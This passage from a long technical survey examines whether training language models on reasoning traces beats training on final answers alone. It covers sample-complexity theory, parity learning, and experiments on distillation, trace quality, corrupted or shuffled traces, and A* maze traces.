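$$m = \frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\mathcal{I}(\varepsilon)}$$

The rate is $d/\varepsilon$ with answers alone and $d/\mathcal{I}$ with traces, where $d$ now stands for the size of the class in general.

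Take a class of a million rules. Suppose the rival hardest to rule out gives different answers on 1 per cent of inputs and different traces on half of all inputs. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8. Leaving $\delta$ aside, the learner needs 13.8/0.01, or about 1,380 answers. The CoT information is −ln 0.5 = 0.693, so the learner needs 13.8/0.693, or about 20 traces. With either amount of data, the rival has a chance of about one in a million of still fitting all of it. But with a million rules in the class, at least one such rival could easily fit. To reduce the chance of that to 5 per cent, the learner needs about 1,680 answers or 25 traces.

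The gain from traces depends entirely on that hardest rival. If it follows the correct steps every time but miscopies the result on 1 per cent of inputs, its traces differ from the true ones only on those inputs, so a trace is no more useful than an answer for ruling it out. At the other extreme, if each trace stated the whole rule, one example would be enough. As long as the true rule is in the class, $\mathcal{I}(\varepsilon)$ is at least $\varepsilon$, so having the traces can't increase the number of examples needed.

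Altabaa and colleagues tested the measure on classes small enough for a computer to check every rule. One consisted of finite automata, machines that read a string one symbol at a time, move between a few states and accept or reject the string according to the state they end in. The trace was the list of states. The learner picked at random among the automata that fitted its data, and the researchers repeated this 500 times. For strings of ten symbols, the theory predicted that one trace would be worth about 600 answers, and in the simulations traces reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Traces of longer strings were more valuable because they covered more of the machine. Most of the benefit came from the early part of the trace.

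The gain was far smaller for the other class of rules. Each rule in this class gives the last eight bits weights of −1, 0 or 1, appends a 1 if the weighted sum is at least zero, and runs for 16 steps. The theory predicted a sixfold saving, and the simulations showed about a fivefold one. Any rule in this class that ever gave a wrong answer did so on at least about 5 per cent of inputs, so the learner could rule it out fairly quickly from answers alone. The hundredfold savings therefore come from one favourable case. In both experiments the learner could check every candidate rule, which is impossible for a language model.

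### Enough information, but no feasible way to use it

Finding a rule that fits the data can be much harder than collecting enough data. Joshi and colleagues give the extreme example of learning any computer program up to a certain length from its answers. The number of answers needed grows only with the program's length, even if it runs for a very long time, but no algorithm can reliably find a short program that fits the answers.

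Parity is a simpler case. The input is a string of eight bits, and the answer is whether a hidden set of four positions, say 1, 3, 4 and 7, contains an odd or even number of ones. In 10010110, those positions hold 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the answer is "odd". A trace can show that positions 1 and 3 together are odd, positions 4 and 7 together are even, and odd combined with even is odd.

With 64 bits and 32 hidden positions, there are about $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ possible sets. Any two sets give different answers on exactly half of all strings, so each example eliminates about half of the remaining candidates, and a little over 60 examples should identify the right one. Finding it can also take little computation. Each example gives a linear equation modulo 2, where only odd and even matter, and Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, recovers the hidden set from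 these equations.

Neural networks, however, normally learn by gradient descent, which reduces the error through many small changes. In parity, a nearly correct guess doesn't reduce the error, because a set with 31 of the 32 right positions and one wrong one gives the right answer half the time, no better than a coin toss. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, use an earlier theorem to quantify this. The variance of the gradient across hidden sets is at most the squared size of the model's gradient divided by the number of possible sets. With $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ sets, a tiny error in calculating the gradient is enough to hide which one is correct.

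Intermediate results split the problem into smaller steps. The first result depends on just two of the 64 bits, so there are only 2,016 possible pairs. Each later result combines two earlier ones in the same way. At every stage, the gradient distinguishes the correct pair from the others.

*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) gave the first proof that training on intermediate results helps a neural network learn. The proof covers a simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one token at a time. Given intermediate results, the network learned parity in a number of updates that grew polynomially with the length of the string, but with answers alone its error stayed near one half unless the number of updates grew exponentially. The paper also reports experiments on strings of 8 to 256 bits with a transformer, the kind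 of network behind today's language models. The transformer learned the 32-bit problem easily with intermediate results, but without them it had learned nothing about the problem after more than two million training steps.

Kim and Suzuki similarly proved that a one-layer transformer can learn the hidden set in a single update if the training data includes the intermediate results. In their experiments with 64-bit strings, the form of training also mattered.

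| Training on 32 hidden positions | Result |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | Stuck at the level of guessing |
| Intermediate results as targets, with the model building on its own earlier steps | Improved on some steps, then became unstable; final answers no better than guessing |
| Intermediate results as targets, with the correct earlier steps supplied | Solved |
| Model's own earlier steps, with later steps blocked until it had learned the earlier ones | Solved |

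SFT on traces works like the third row, since the model predicts each token from the correct preceding text. An early mistake therefore doesn't spoil the training signal for later tokens.

Wies and colleagues proved that gradient descent on the full data fails to learn parity from answers, but they note that training on random samples can learn it efficiently from a specially designed starting point. Their proof therefore doesn't show that no neural network can learn parity from answers. The successes also relied heavily on built-in help. In Kim and Suzuki's transformer, a fixed component already calculated the parity of two bits, so the model only had to learn which pairs to choose.

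For other problems, the obstacle applies to every fast algorithm. Joshi and colleagues studied rules that take a weighted sum of the last $d$ bits, compare it with a threshold to get the next bit, and repeat. About $d^2$ answers contain enough information to learn such a rule, no matter how many steps it runs for. Yet under standard assumptions in cryptography, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn these rules from answers well enough to do even slightly better than guessing. With traces, each step becomes a linear inequality, and linear programming can find suitable weights in polynomial time. Joshi and colleagues call this computational difference perhaps the biggest advantage of training on traces.

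Wies and colleagues proved that a network can learn any function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, if the training data shows every intermediate value of a circuit that calculates it. People who write solutions leave out most of those values. Wies and colleagues left open whether a few well-chosen ones would bring the same advantage.

### Where real data break the assumptions

The favourable results for traces assume that some rule in the class reproduces every training trace exactly. One mistaken step can break this assumption, and the audits of benchmark solutions found many mistakes. The assumption can also fail because the model is too limited to follow the method in a trace. *CoT Information* gives an example where traces then do harm. One rule in the class gets every answer right, but no rule can reproduce any of the traces. If a learner minimises errors on full traces,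 all the rules score equally badly and it may pick any of them, whereas a learner that ignored the traces would find the right one. SFT is less brittle because its loss adds up over tokens, so the model can still learn from a trace that it can only partly match.

The theorems also assume that all the traces come from one rule, so each input has only one correct trace. Real collections mix sources. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) cites MathInstruct, which combines 13 sets of worked reasoning. Similar questions in it may be explained in words or solved with short programs, depending on the source. The paper proves that, under cryptographic assumptions, even two sources can make learning infeasible again, although every trace is correct and both sources always agree on the answer.

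Learning from several sources' traces can be hard even if the learner knows who wrote each one. It can fit one predictor to each source, but each predictor is reliable only on the kind of question its source contributed. For a new question, the learner may have no feasible way to tell which predictor to use. This difficulty disappears if the learner can submit one attempt per source and needs only one to be right, or if it can choose which source to ask as it goes along. For the second case, Joshi and colleagues give an efficient method in which the number of traces needed from each source doesn't depend on the target error rate. Their negative results are about worst cases, so they don't imply that any particular mixture of real traces is hard to learn from.

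Many questions have more than one acceptable response, just as a theorem can have several valid proofs. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) shows that maximising the likelihood of the examples, as SFT does, can fail on such questions. It proposes another method, for which the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible definitions of a correct answer.

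*PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) compares learning from demonstrations, which show one correct response per question, with learning from a checker, which marks each response the learner proposes as correct or incorrect. If no question has more than $\ell$ correct responses, the number of demonstrations needed to reach error rate $\varepsilon$ can grow as $1/\varepsilon^{\ell}$, even in classes where a learner with a checker needs only about $1/\varepsilon$ attempts. In such a class with $\ell = 3$, halving the error rate would take eight times as many demonstrations but only about twice as many attempts with a checker.

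In some classes, no number of demonstrations is enough. In one example, every question has the possible responses 1, 2 and 3. Either 1 is always correct, along with 2 or 3 depending on the question, or 2 and 3 are always correct and 1 never is. A learner with a checker can propose 1 once, then always answer 1 if the checker accepts it and 2 if it doesn't. But if the demonstrations never use 1, the learner can't tell whether 1 is correct or predict whether a new question calls for 2 or 3.

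## Does fine-tuning on worked solutions beat fine-tuning on answers?

The theory favours traces, but it describes learners much simpler than a language model. A more direct test is to fine-tune the same model on the same questions, once with the steps in the target text and once without. Adding the steps usually helps, often by a lot. The exceptions are models that had too few examples or were too weak to write correct steps of their own.

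### Early experiments

Three papers from 2021 made this comparison. Their models were far weaker than today's, so the scores themselves are history.

Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, their set of grade-school word problems. It solved 20.6 per cent of the test problems when trained to write out the solution, but only 5.2 per cent when trained to give just the answer. Part of this gap may come from a calculator. The training solutions marked each calculation, and at test time a calculator supplied the result whenever the model wrote such a mark. A model that writes only the answer has no intermediate calculations for the calculator to do.

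*Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) calls the written steps a scratchpad and uses tasks for which a program can generate them. To add 29 and 57, the model writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, then 86. The researchers fine-tuned models of up to a billion parameters on 100,000 sums with numbers of up to eight digits. Models above a certain size learned to add with the scratchpad, but even the largest failed without it. With the scratchpad, the larger models also did better on nine- and ten-digit numbers, which were not in the training data.

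Nye and colleagues then had models evaluate polynomials and predict the output of Python programs. For programs, the scratchpad listed each line as it ran and the value of every variable afterwards.

| Task | Model size (parameters) | Answer only (%) | Steps, then answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials | 8 billion | 31.8 | 50.7 |
| Short artificial programs | 137 billion | 20 | 41.5 |
| Real programs, 374 training tasks | 137 billion | 10.3 | 5.1 |
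| Real programs, about 17,000 more added | 137 billion | 5.1 | 17.3 |

With only 374 training tasks, the scratchpad model did worse than the model fine-tuned on answers. This seems to conflict with the theory that traces reduce the number of examples a learner needs. But a task counted as solved only if the model got all three test inputs right, and one wrong step can spoil a long trace. When each input was counted separately, the scratchpad model was slightly ahead, with 24.6 per cent against 22.0.

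To get more data, the researchers had a model write new programs for the same tasks and ran them to record the steps. Many of these programs may not have solved their task, but the trace of a faulty program still accurately records what it does. The extra data more than tripled the scratchpad model's accuracy but halved the accuracy of the model trained on outputs alone. Adding traces of programs from coding contests and millions of one-line examples raised the scratchpad model's accuracy to 26.6 per cent.

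Writing out the steps before answering lowered accuracy on the MATH competition problems. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) on an equal mix of examples that asked for a final answer and examples that asked for a full solution. When asked for the answer directly, this model got 6.9 per cent right, compared with 6.3 per cent for a model fine-tuned on answers alone. The difference is about 30 questions out of 5,000 and could be chance. When the mixed model wrote a solution first, its accuracy fell to 5.3 per cent.

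Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that early mistakes led to more mistakes and ruined the rest of the solution. In another experiment, they gave a smaller GPT-2 the whole correct solution except the final answer, and even with that help it got only about 40 per cent of the answers right. A scratchpad keeps earlier results available for later steps, but, as the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it doesn't check whether each step follows from the last.

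### Full traces against worked solutions

Current models can usually write a coherent solution, so newer experiments test whether the full trace, with its checks and dead ends, adds anything to a tidy solution. The most thorough comparison, *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), measures how the fine-tuning target affects what a model later gains from reinforcement learning.

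The study used 43,500 mathematics questions from OpenThoughts-114K, a public collection of responses by DeepSeek-R1, and kept only responses with correct final answers and fewer than 8,192 tokens. Each response consists of a long trace followed by a tidy solution. One version of the training data included both parts, and the other included only the solution. The two versions therefore have the same questions, teacher model and final answers.

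Rahman and colleagues sometimes describe the shorter target as "final answers alone", but their printed example is a worked solution in five numbered steps. Their experiment therefore compared traces with worked solutions and included no model trained on answers alone.

They fine-tuned two starting models on each version. One was Llama-3.2-3B-Base, a small open model from Meta, and the other was the same model after further pre-training on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. For reference, they included Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained. All five models then went through reinforcement learning under three kinds of weak supervision:

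- **Scarce data:** the training set had only eight problems.
- **Noisy rewards:** 70 per cent of the answer keys were wrong. As in Zhu and Kang's experiments, the wrong keys were a model's own mistakes, in this case its most common wrong answer to each problem.
- **Proxy rewards:** there was no answer key, and the most common answer among 16 rollouts counted as correct.

The paper plots learning curves on several tests, including 500 problems from MATH and a set of science questions. The table shows how much each model improved during reinforcement learning.

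| Starting model | Fine-tuning target | Eight problems | 70% wrong keys | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | Meta's own post-training | None | None | None |
| Base | Worked solution | None | None | None |
| Base | Trace and solution | Modest | None to speak of | Modest |
| Extra mathematics | Worked solution | Little or none | Modest | Little or none |
| Extra mathematics | Trace and solution | Large | Large | Large |

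Traces were the deciding factor in most of these conditions, but the model fine-tuned on them gained little without the extra mathematical pre-training, and almost nothing when most of the answer keys were wrong.

Training on the traces also used more tokens, about a billion against 270 million for the worked solutions. Rahman and colleagues argue that both amounts are negligible beside the 52 billion tokens of further pre-training. This is a good argument for the models that had that pre-training. But the other pair went straight from the base model to fine-tuning, where the traces supplied nearly four times as much text. No run tested whether a larger set of worked solutions would have closed the gap. The comparison also covers only one small model in one subject.

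### Saturation and faithful reasoning

Rahman and colleagues explain the result by how quickly a model exhausts what it can learn from its rewards. They define saturation as the first update at which the average training reward reaches 99 per cent of its highest value in the run. By then, nearly all rollouts earn the same reward on most problems, so most useful learning has to happen earlier.

They had already measured saturation in models without the special fine-tuning, using eight mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extensive mathematical pre-training, took 302 updates to saturate and had gained 29.7 points on the MATH test problems by then. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct saturated after 55 updates and gained 10.8 points.

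Llama seems to have reached a high reward quickly by memorising answers rather than by finding a general method. When the researchers replaced more and more of the answer keys with wrong ones, its training reward rose almost exactly as before, but its test results got worse once half the keys were wrong.

The other part of the explanation is what Rahman and colleagues call faithfulness: whether the written reasoning supports the final answer, right or wrong. OpenAI's o3 judged the faithfulness of sampled responses. On mathematics, the reasoning supported Llama's correct answers much less often than Qwen's. Llama's responses were also more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of exploration doesn't explain its poor results. Fine-tuning on traces increased the share of faithful responses and delayed saturation.

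This account is plausible. Working out the answers to eight problems gives a model practice it can use on a ninth, but attaching remembered answers to loosely related text doesn't. However, the experiment didn't isolate faithfulness. Fine-tuning on traces also made the model's responses much longer, and either change could have delayed saturation. The faithfulness scores also come from small samples of 16 responses to each of eight problems at each point in training. Two other AI judges agreed fairly well with o3.

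### Distillation from a stronger model

In 2021 Nye and colleagues suggested rewarding correct answers so that models would learn to use a scratchpad without being shown any steps. By 2025 this approach worked well enough for the company DeepSeek to compare it with training on traces. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports two ways of training Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. One was reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems for more than 10,000 training steps. The other was distillation by SFT on 800,000 responses from DeepSeek-R1, with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

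| Test | Reinforcement learning (%) | SFT on R1's responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 attempts | 60.0 | 83.3 |
| MATH (500 problems) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Distillation did better on every test and needed far less computing power for the 32B model. But the comparison doesn't isolate the value of a trace, because R1 is a much larger model that had itself been through reinforcement learning. Its responses passed on the results of training that the 32B model could not have done alone. DeepSeek's researchers recommended distillation as an economical way to train small models, but thought that further advances might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

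Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, call such comparisons "apples-to-oranges" because a stronger teacher supplies knowledge as well as ways of reasoning. To try to separate the two, they had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B attempt each MATH training question 256 times and discarded the questions it never solved. They then fine-tuned it on correct responses from QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model, using up to four for each remaining question. Because the small model had already solved each of these questions at least once, they assumed that the responses contained little new knowledge.

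The model's accuracy on the MATH test problems rose by about 8 points, but with 256 attempts per problem it solved no more of them than before. By contrast, DeepSeek had fine-tuned the same small model on its 800,000 responses, and that version solved 70.0 per cent of the 2025 AIME problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 56.7 per cent for the original.

Kim and colleagues conclude that reasoning patterns make a model more reliable on problems it can already solve, while new knowledge lets it solve additional problems. Their experiment supports the first claim well. The second is less certain because DeepSeek's dataset was more than 25 times as large as theirs and was not limited to questions the small model could already solve. The AIME difference is also only four problems out of 30.

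Experiments with smaller and public trace datasets, including Hochlehnert and colleagues' reruns of s1.1 and OpenThinker, also favour fine-tuning on traces. Li, Cao and colleagues, in *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, found that a model can learn long-form reasoning from relatively little data, provided the traces have the right structure. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, fine-tuned models on reasoning from significantly weaker ones and saw improvements across a wide range of tasks, so a stronger teacher's knowledge can't explain all the benefit of traces.

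### A better method, or more tokens?

A transformer does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so a model that writes 500 tokens before its answer can do far more computation than one that answers immediately. The gains from worked solutions and traces may therefore come from the model learning a better method from their content, or simply from it learning to write more before it answers.

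Nye and colleagues tested whether training on steps helps a model that can't write them out when it answers. They took models that had learned addition with a scratchpad and trained them further to give the sum directly. These models did no better than ones that had never seen a scratchpad. Hendrycks and colleagues' model did gain from training on solutions even when it answered directly, but the gain was tiny.

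The addition experiment shows that the model needs to write something, but it doesn't establish that any text would work. In long addition, the written steps include the carried digits that the next step uses.

Generating more text doesn't help much if the model can't use it well. *DeepSeek-R1* compares R1 with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that wasn't trained to reason at length, on 366 competition problems from 2024. R1 solved 61.8 per cent, writing an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while GPT-4o solved 24.7 per cent with 711 tokens. Taking the most common answer from 16 GPT-4o attempts used more tokens than R1 did but barely improved GPT-4o's score.

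R1 and GPT-4o differ in many other ways, so the two 32B models in the table above make a fairer comparison. The one trained by reinforcement learning scored 60.0 per cent on the AIME with a majority vote of 64 attempts. The distilled model, which had the same starting point, scored 72.6 per cent with a single attempt. These results show that extra attempts are a poor substitute for a good trace, but they don't test a longer single attempt, where later steps can correct earlier ones in a way that separate attempts can't.

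Kim and colleagues provide the best evidence that the content of worked solutions matters independently of their length. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on its own correct solutions to the MATH training questions, using up to eight per question. Its test accuracy rose only from 62.6 to 63.4 per cent. They then fine-tuned the original model on correct solutions written by a version of it that had been through reinforcement learning. This raised its accuracy to 74.2 per cent, almost the same as the 74.8 per cent of the model that wrote the solutions.

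The better solutions were not noticeably longer than the original model's own, and they contained fewer words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which researchers often treat as signs of careful reasoning. Kim and colleagues couldn't identify what made them better. The experiment used one small model and one subject, but the two sets of solutions were similar in length and all reached the right answer. Fine-tuning on the better set produced a model that was almost 11 points more accurate than fine-tuning on the other.

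## What makes a trace a good training example?

Kim and colleagues' two sets of solutions were equally correct and about equally long, yet one improved the model far more than the other, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Others have looked for the reason by varying one property at a time: how much of the search a trace shows, how well it suits the student model, whether its steps are true, and how many traces the student is trained on.

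### Proofs that show how someone found them

In *Data for Mathematical Copilots*, Frieder, Bayer and colleagues (2024) argue that finished proofs are poor material for training an assistant to mathematicians. Most datasets pair a theorem with its proof, and the proof leaves out the guesses, examples and failed attempts that led to it. Mathematicians have good reasons to write this way, since journals limit pages and require only that a proof be correct. Frieder and colleagues want datasets of what the mathematician George Pólya called "motivated proofs", in which the reader can see where each step comes from.

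Their example is Cantor's theorem. Suppose a function $f$ assigns a subset of $X$ to every element of $X$. The theorem states that $f$ always misses at least one subset. The usual proof defines the subset $\{x \in X : x \notin f(x)\}$ and checks that $f$ misses it. A motivated proof treats the missed subset as an unknown and writes it as all elements with some property $P$. For every $y \in X$, this subset must differ from $f(y)$, so it must contain an element that $f(y)$ lacks or lack one that $f(y)$ contains. The only element at hand is $y$, so it is natural to try $y$. Then $P(y)$ must be true when $y \notin f(y)$ and false when $y \in f(y)$, which determines $P$ and produces the same subset as before.

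The paper also proposes recording workflows, the routine sequences of steps in a branch of mathematics. To bound the growth of a solution to a differential equation, for instance, a mathematician picks a quantity such as its energy, works out how fast that quantity changes, bounds the rate and applies a standard inequality. A dataset could store each stage with text connecting them. Frieder and colleagues suggest collecting workflows from lectures, seminars and videos of mathematicians thinking aloud, and perhaps from studies that follow a research project from start to finish.

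They prompted two models, o1-preview and Llama 3.2-90B, to write and recognise motivated proofs of five theorems, but did not train a model on such proofs. Instead of explaining a step, the models often added a remark that only sounded like a reason. When judging single proofs, o1-preview was right 52 times out of 54, but Llama was right only 33 times and accepted most of the proofs with such remarks. A developer who used a weak model to select motivated proofs could therefore collect proofs that only sound motivated.

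*The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest test of the proposal. The researchers asked former math contestants to solve 50 problems and write down their thinking in great detail. A model trained on the first version did badly, so the volunteers revised it three times. They first added headings such as "But wait..." to mark obstacles, then added a section on simple special cases, and finally tried to present intermediate results in the order a solver would find them. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on each version and tested it on 256 competition problems. For comparison, they used traces that the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview wrote for the same 50 problems.

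| Training data | Examples | Average accuracy (%) | Majority vote of 64 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ's traces | 50 | 19.3 | 33.6 |
| Solutions by a model not trained for long reasoning | 4,953 | 11.5 | 14.5 |
| Volunteers, first version | 50 | 5.5 | 15.2 |
| Volunteers, fourth version | 50 | 4.5 | 13.3 |
| Fourth version, rewritten by a model | 50 | 10.0 | 15.6 |

The volunteers' accounts were nearly as long as QwQ's traces, so length doesn't explain the gap. But Du and colleagues noticed that people usually write up a solution after they have found it, reconstructing their reasoning. The experiment is strong evidence against paying experts for such reconstructions, but much weaker evidence against collecting records made while the mathematician is still searching, which Frieder and colleagues would most like to have. QwQ and the student also came from the same developer, so QwQ's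 style may have suited the student unusually well.

### Is a tidier trace a worse one?

A more direct way to measure what the search in a trace contributes is to remove it. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, used 4,618 of QwQ's responses, each with a long stretch of thinking followed by a tidy solution. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct averaged 56.7 per cent on four mathematics tests before fine-tuning and 66.3 per cent after fine-tuning on the full responses. When it was fine-tuned on the solutions alone, it averaged 49.5 per cent, which is worse than before fine-tuning. That version also wrote much shorter responses, which may explain some of the loss.

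The same researchers also trained the model on short solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection, and it again got worse. Its accuracy on 500 MATH problems fell from 84.8 to 70.4 per cent, whereas training on QwQ's traces raised it to 89.2. This comparison is less controlled because the short solutions and the traces came from different sources. The paper's example of a short solution gives 100 as the answer, but the correct answer is 901.

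Skipped steps are one likely cause of the damage. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, point out that experts write for human readers, who can fill in a gap such as "solving with the quadratic formula, we obtain". A model trained on that sentence learns to skip to a result it can't reliably calculate in one step. In one geometry solution, the expert never explained why an angle was acute. The researchers had the student model rewrite fewer than 1,000 expert solutions in its own words, with the original in view, to supply the missing steps. Training on the rewritten solutions raised the chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts by up to 31 per cent.

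But rewriting can introduce a different fault. Because the model is given the result it has to reach, it sometimes forces the derivation, for example by ignoring an inconvenient part of an expression. Mendes and colleagues therefore added a penalty for text that a model would produce if given only the key results. Training the student simply to imitate the rewritten solutions made its reasoning worse on new problems.

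Shortening a trace isn't always harmful. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) compares fine-tuning on a model's original formal proofs, which a computer can check, with fine-tuning on simplified versions of them, whose average length was cut from 147 to 85. The simplified proofs gave slightly better results on miniF2F, a standard test of formal proving. A proof checker rejects a proof with a gap, so this editing can remove detours but not steps the argument needs. Ordinary traces seem to contain some dispensable text too. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) reports early results in which models learned better from traces with whole segments removed.

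These results are consistent if a trace must include every step the student needs but can omit some of the rest. Developers can also get failed attempts from models, which write them out in full. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a training set for olympiad mathematics that includes model-generated examples of finding gaps in proofs and revising failed ones.

### Traces that don't suit the student

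Student models differ in which steps they need. In *MiCoTA*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models of different sizes on long traces from 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. A 14-billion-parameter student gained two to four points on average across five mathematics tests, but students with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters lost seven to nine.

SFT teaches a model to copy a trace's style as well as its content, so a small model can learn to restart and repeat "wait" before it can use these habits to find a mistake. It then writes far more steps than before, each of which could introduce an error, and may not finish within the length limit. In one response, a student model trained on long traces wrote "wait" 209 times.

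MiCoTA puts a medium-sized model between the teacher and the student:

1. The 32-billion-parameter teacher writes long traces for 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset, and the researchers discard those that are too long or have wrong answers.
2. They fine-tune a 14-billion-parameter assistant on these traces.
3. They merge the assistant's parameters from before and after this training. The merged model still reasons step by step but writes about half as much.
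4. The merged assistant writes new traces for the problems, and the small student trains on those.

The table gives average scores on the five tests.

| Student's parameters | Before training | Teacher's long traces | Assistant's long traces | Merged assistant's shorter traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 45.9 | 40.5 | 44.9 | 49.4 |
| 3 billion | 39.4 | 31.9 | 33.1 | 43.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 30.3 | 21.3 | 24.6 | 33.0 |

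For the two smallest students, using a smaller teacher helped much less than using the merged one, whose traces were shorter and closer to ordinary model output. The original teacher's traces clearly harmed the 3-billion-parameter student, whose score fell by almost 17 points on 500 MATH problems. The improvement over the untrained students is less certain. The average gives equal weight to the 2024 AIME, with 30 problems, and another contest with 40. Six extra correct answers on those two tests account for most of the 7-billion-parameter student's gain, and its MATH score dropped slightly. Mixing long and short traces, a simpler method from earlier research, worked almost as well as the merged teacher for the two smallest students.

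Ding and colleagues also measured how surprising each set of traces was to each model, using bits per character, a version of the SFT loss adjusted for text length. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.26 on the teacher's traces and 0.13 on the merged assistant's, so the traces that helped it were also closer to what it would have written. But surprise can't be the full explanation, because the teacher's traces had similar scores for the 7-billion-parameter model (0.20), which got worse, and the 14-billion-parameter model (0.18), which improved.

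Small models can learn from long traces under other conditions, as DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model did with far more data and prior training on mathematics. A trace can also be too short for a student. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) describes a student that learned to answer as briefly as its strong teacher, Kimi-K3, and failed a question because it couldn't work through a set of rules in so little text. Another student, trained on a wordier teacher's answers, used 408 tokens to check the rules one at a time and answered correctly.

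### Can a score predict which traces will help?

Developers could save a lot of training if they could measure in advance how useful a model's traces are to a weaker one. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Trace Legibility*, propose a way to do this. They collected almost 100,000 traces from 12 reasoning models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and word puzzles. They then gave two small models the first part of a trace, asked them to continue it, and repeated this with longer and longer parts. The main score is the small models' average accuracy across these starting points. If their accuracy was 20 per cent after a quarter of the trace, 40 after half, 80 after three-quarters and 100 at the end, the score would be 60.

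GPT-OSS-120B solved the most problems itself (82 per cent) but came 11th of 12 on this score. DeepSeek-R1 solved 77 per cent and came third. R1's traces are long and repetitive, while GPT-OSS-120B writes concisely and seems to skip steps that a weaker reader needs. A small Nemotron model solved the fewest problems (49 per cent) but came first.

That last result is probably misleading. The researchers used only traces with correct answers, so each model was scored only on the problems it solved, which for a weak model are mostly easy ones. A trace also scores well if it mentions the answer early. On a second measure, which gives higher scores to traces that help the reader gradually, the Nemotron model came last, GPT-OSS-120B fourth and R1 seventh. The contrast between GPT-OSS-120B and R1 is more convincing because they solved similar numbers of problems.

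In this experiment, the small models read part of a trace in the prompt and continued it. They were not trained on the traces, and Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning could have a different effect. The scores suggest which teachers to try first, and they are a good reason not to choose a teacher by accuracy alone. Existing reward models are no substitute for these scores, because among correct traces, the ratings from the two models tested had almost no relation to how much a trace helped.

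### Wrong numbers, shuffled steps and swapped traces

Teachers normally care most that a worked example is correct. To test whether correctness matters for models, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each of several damaged versions of their 4,618 traces. In some versions they corrupted the contents of individual steps, and in others the sequence of steps.

| Training traces | Average of four tests (%) |
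|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 56.7 |
| Correct and undamaged | 66.3 |
| Different traces, all with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Half of the digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| 70 per cent of the digits replaced | 62.0 |
| Every digit replaced | 2.7 |
| All sentences with words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0 |
| All thinking steps in random order | 56.1 |
| All thinking steps replaced by steps from other traces | 44.5 |

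Training on traces with wrong answers, or with most of their digits wrong, lowered scores by only a few points, but shuffling the steps eliminated the gain from training. Models trained on shuffled traces still wrote long responses, and more than 92 per cent of these opened with a phrase such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters more than the content of its steps.

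The result has limits. The student could already do arithmetic, so it didn't need to learn it from the traces. Random digits also contain no pattern, so they can't teach the model a wrong method, whereas a trace that cancels digits to simplify 16/64 can. A trace with a wrong final answer may also be sound for most of its length. In SFT, the answer is a few tokens among thousands, so an error there has little influence. In reinforcement learning, the answer determines the direction of the whole update, which is why Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys did much more harm.

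Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (*Beyond Semantics*, 2025) went further and trained models on traces that had nothing to do with the problem. To control everything the models had seen, they trained small models from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. The traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm that at each step explores the cell with the lowest sum of the distance travelled so far and the estimated distance to the goal. Each line of a trace records one cell that the algorithm adds to its list of cells to explore or finishes with, so a program can check every line.

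Some models trained only on mazes and their solutions. A second group also trained on the A\* trace for each maze. For a third group, each maze came with a trace from a different maze, followed by the correct solution to the original maze. Each training set had 500,000 mazes. The table shows the percentage of test mazes solved.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Solutions only | Matching traces | Swapped traces |
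|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Same kind | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Without loops | Cave-like | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| With loops | Same kind | – | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| With loops | Cave-like | – | 62.1 | 95.4 |

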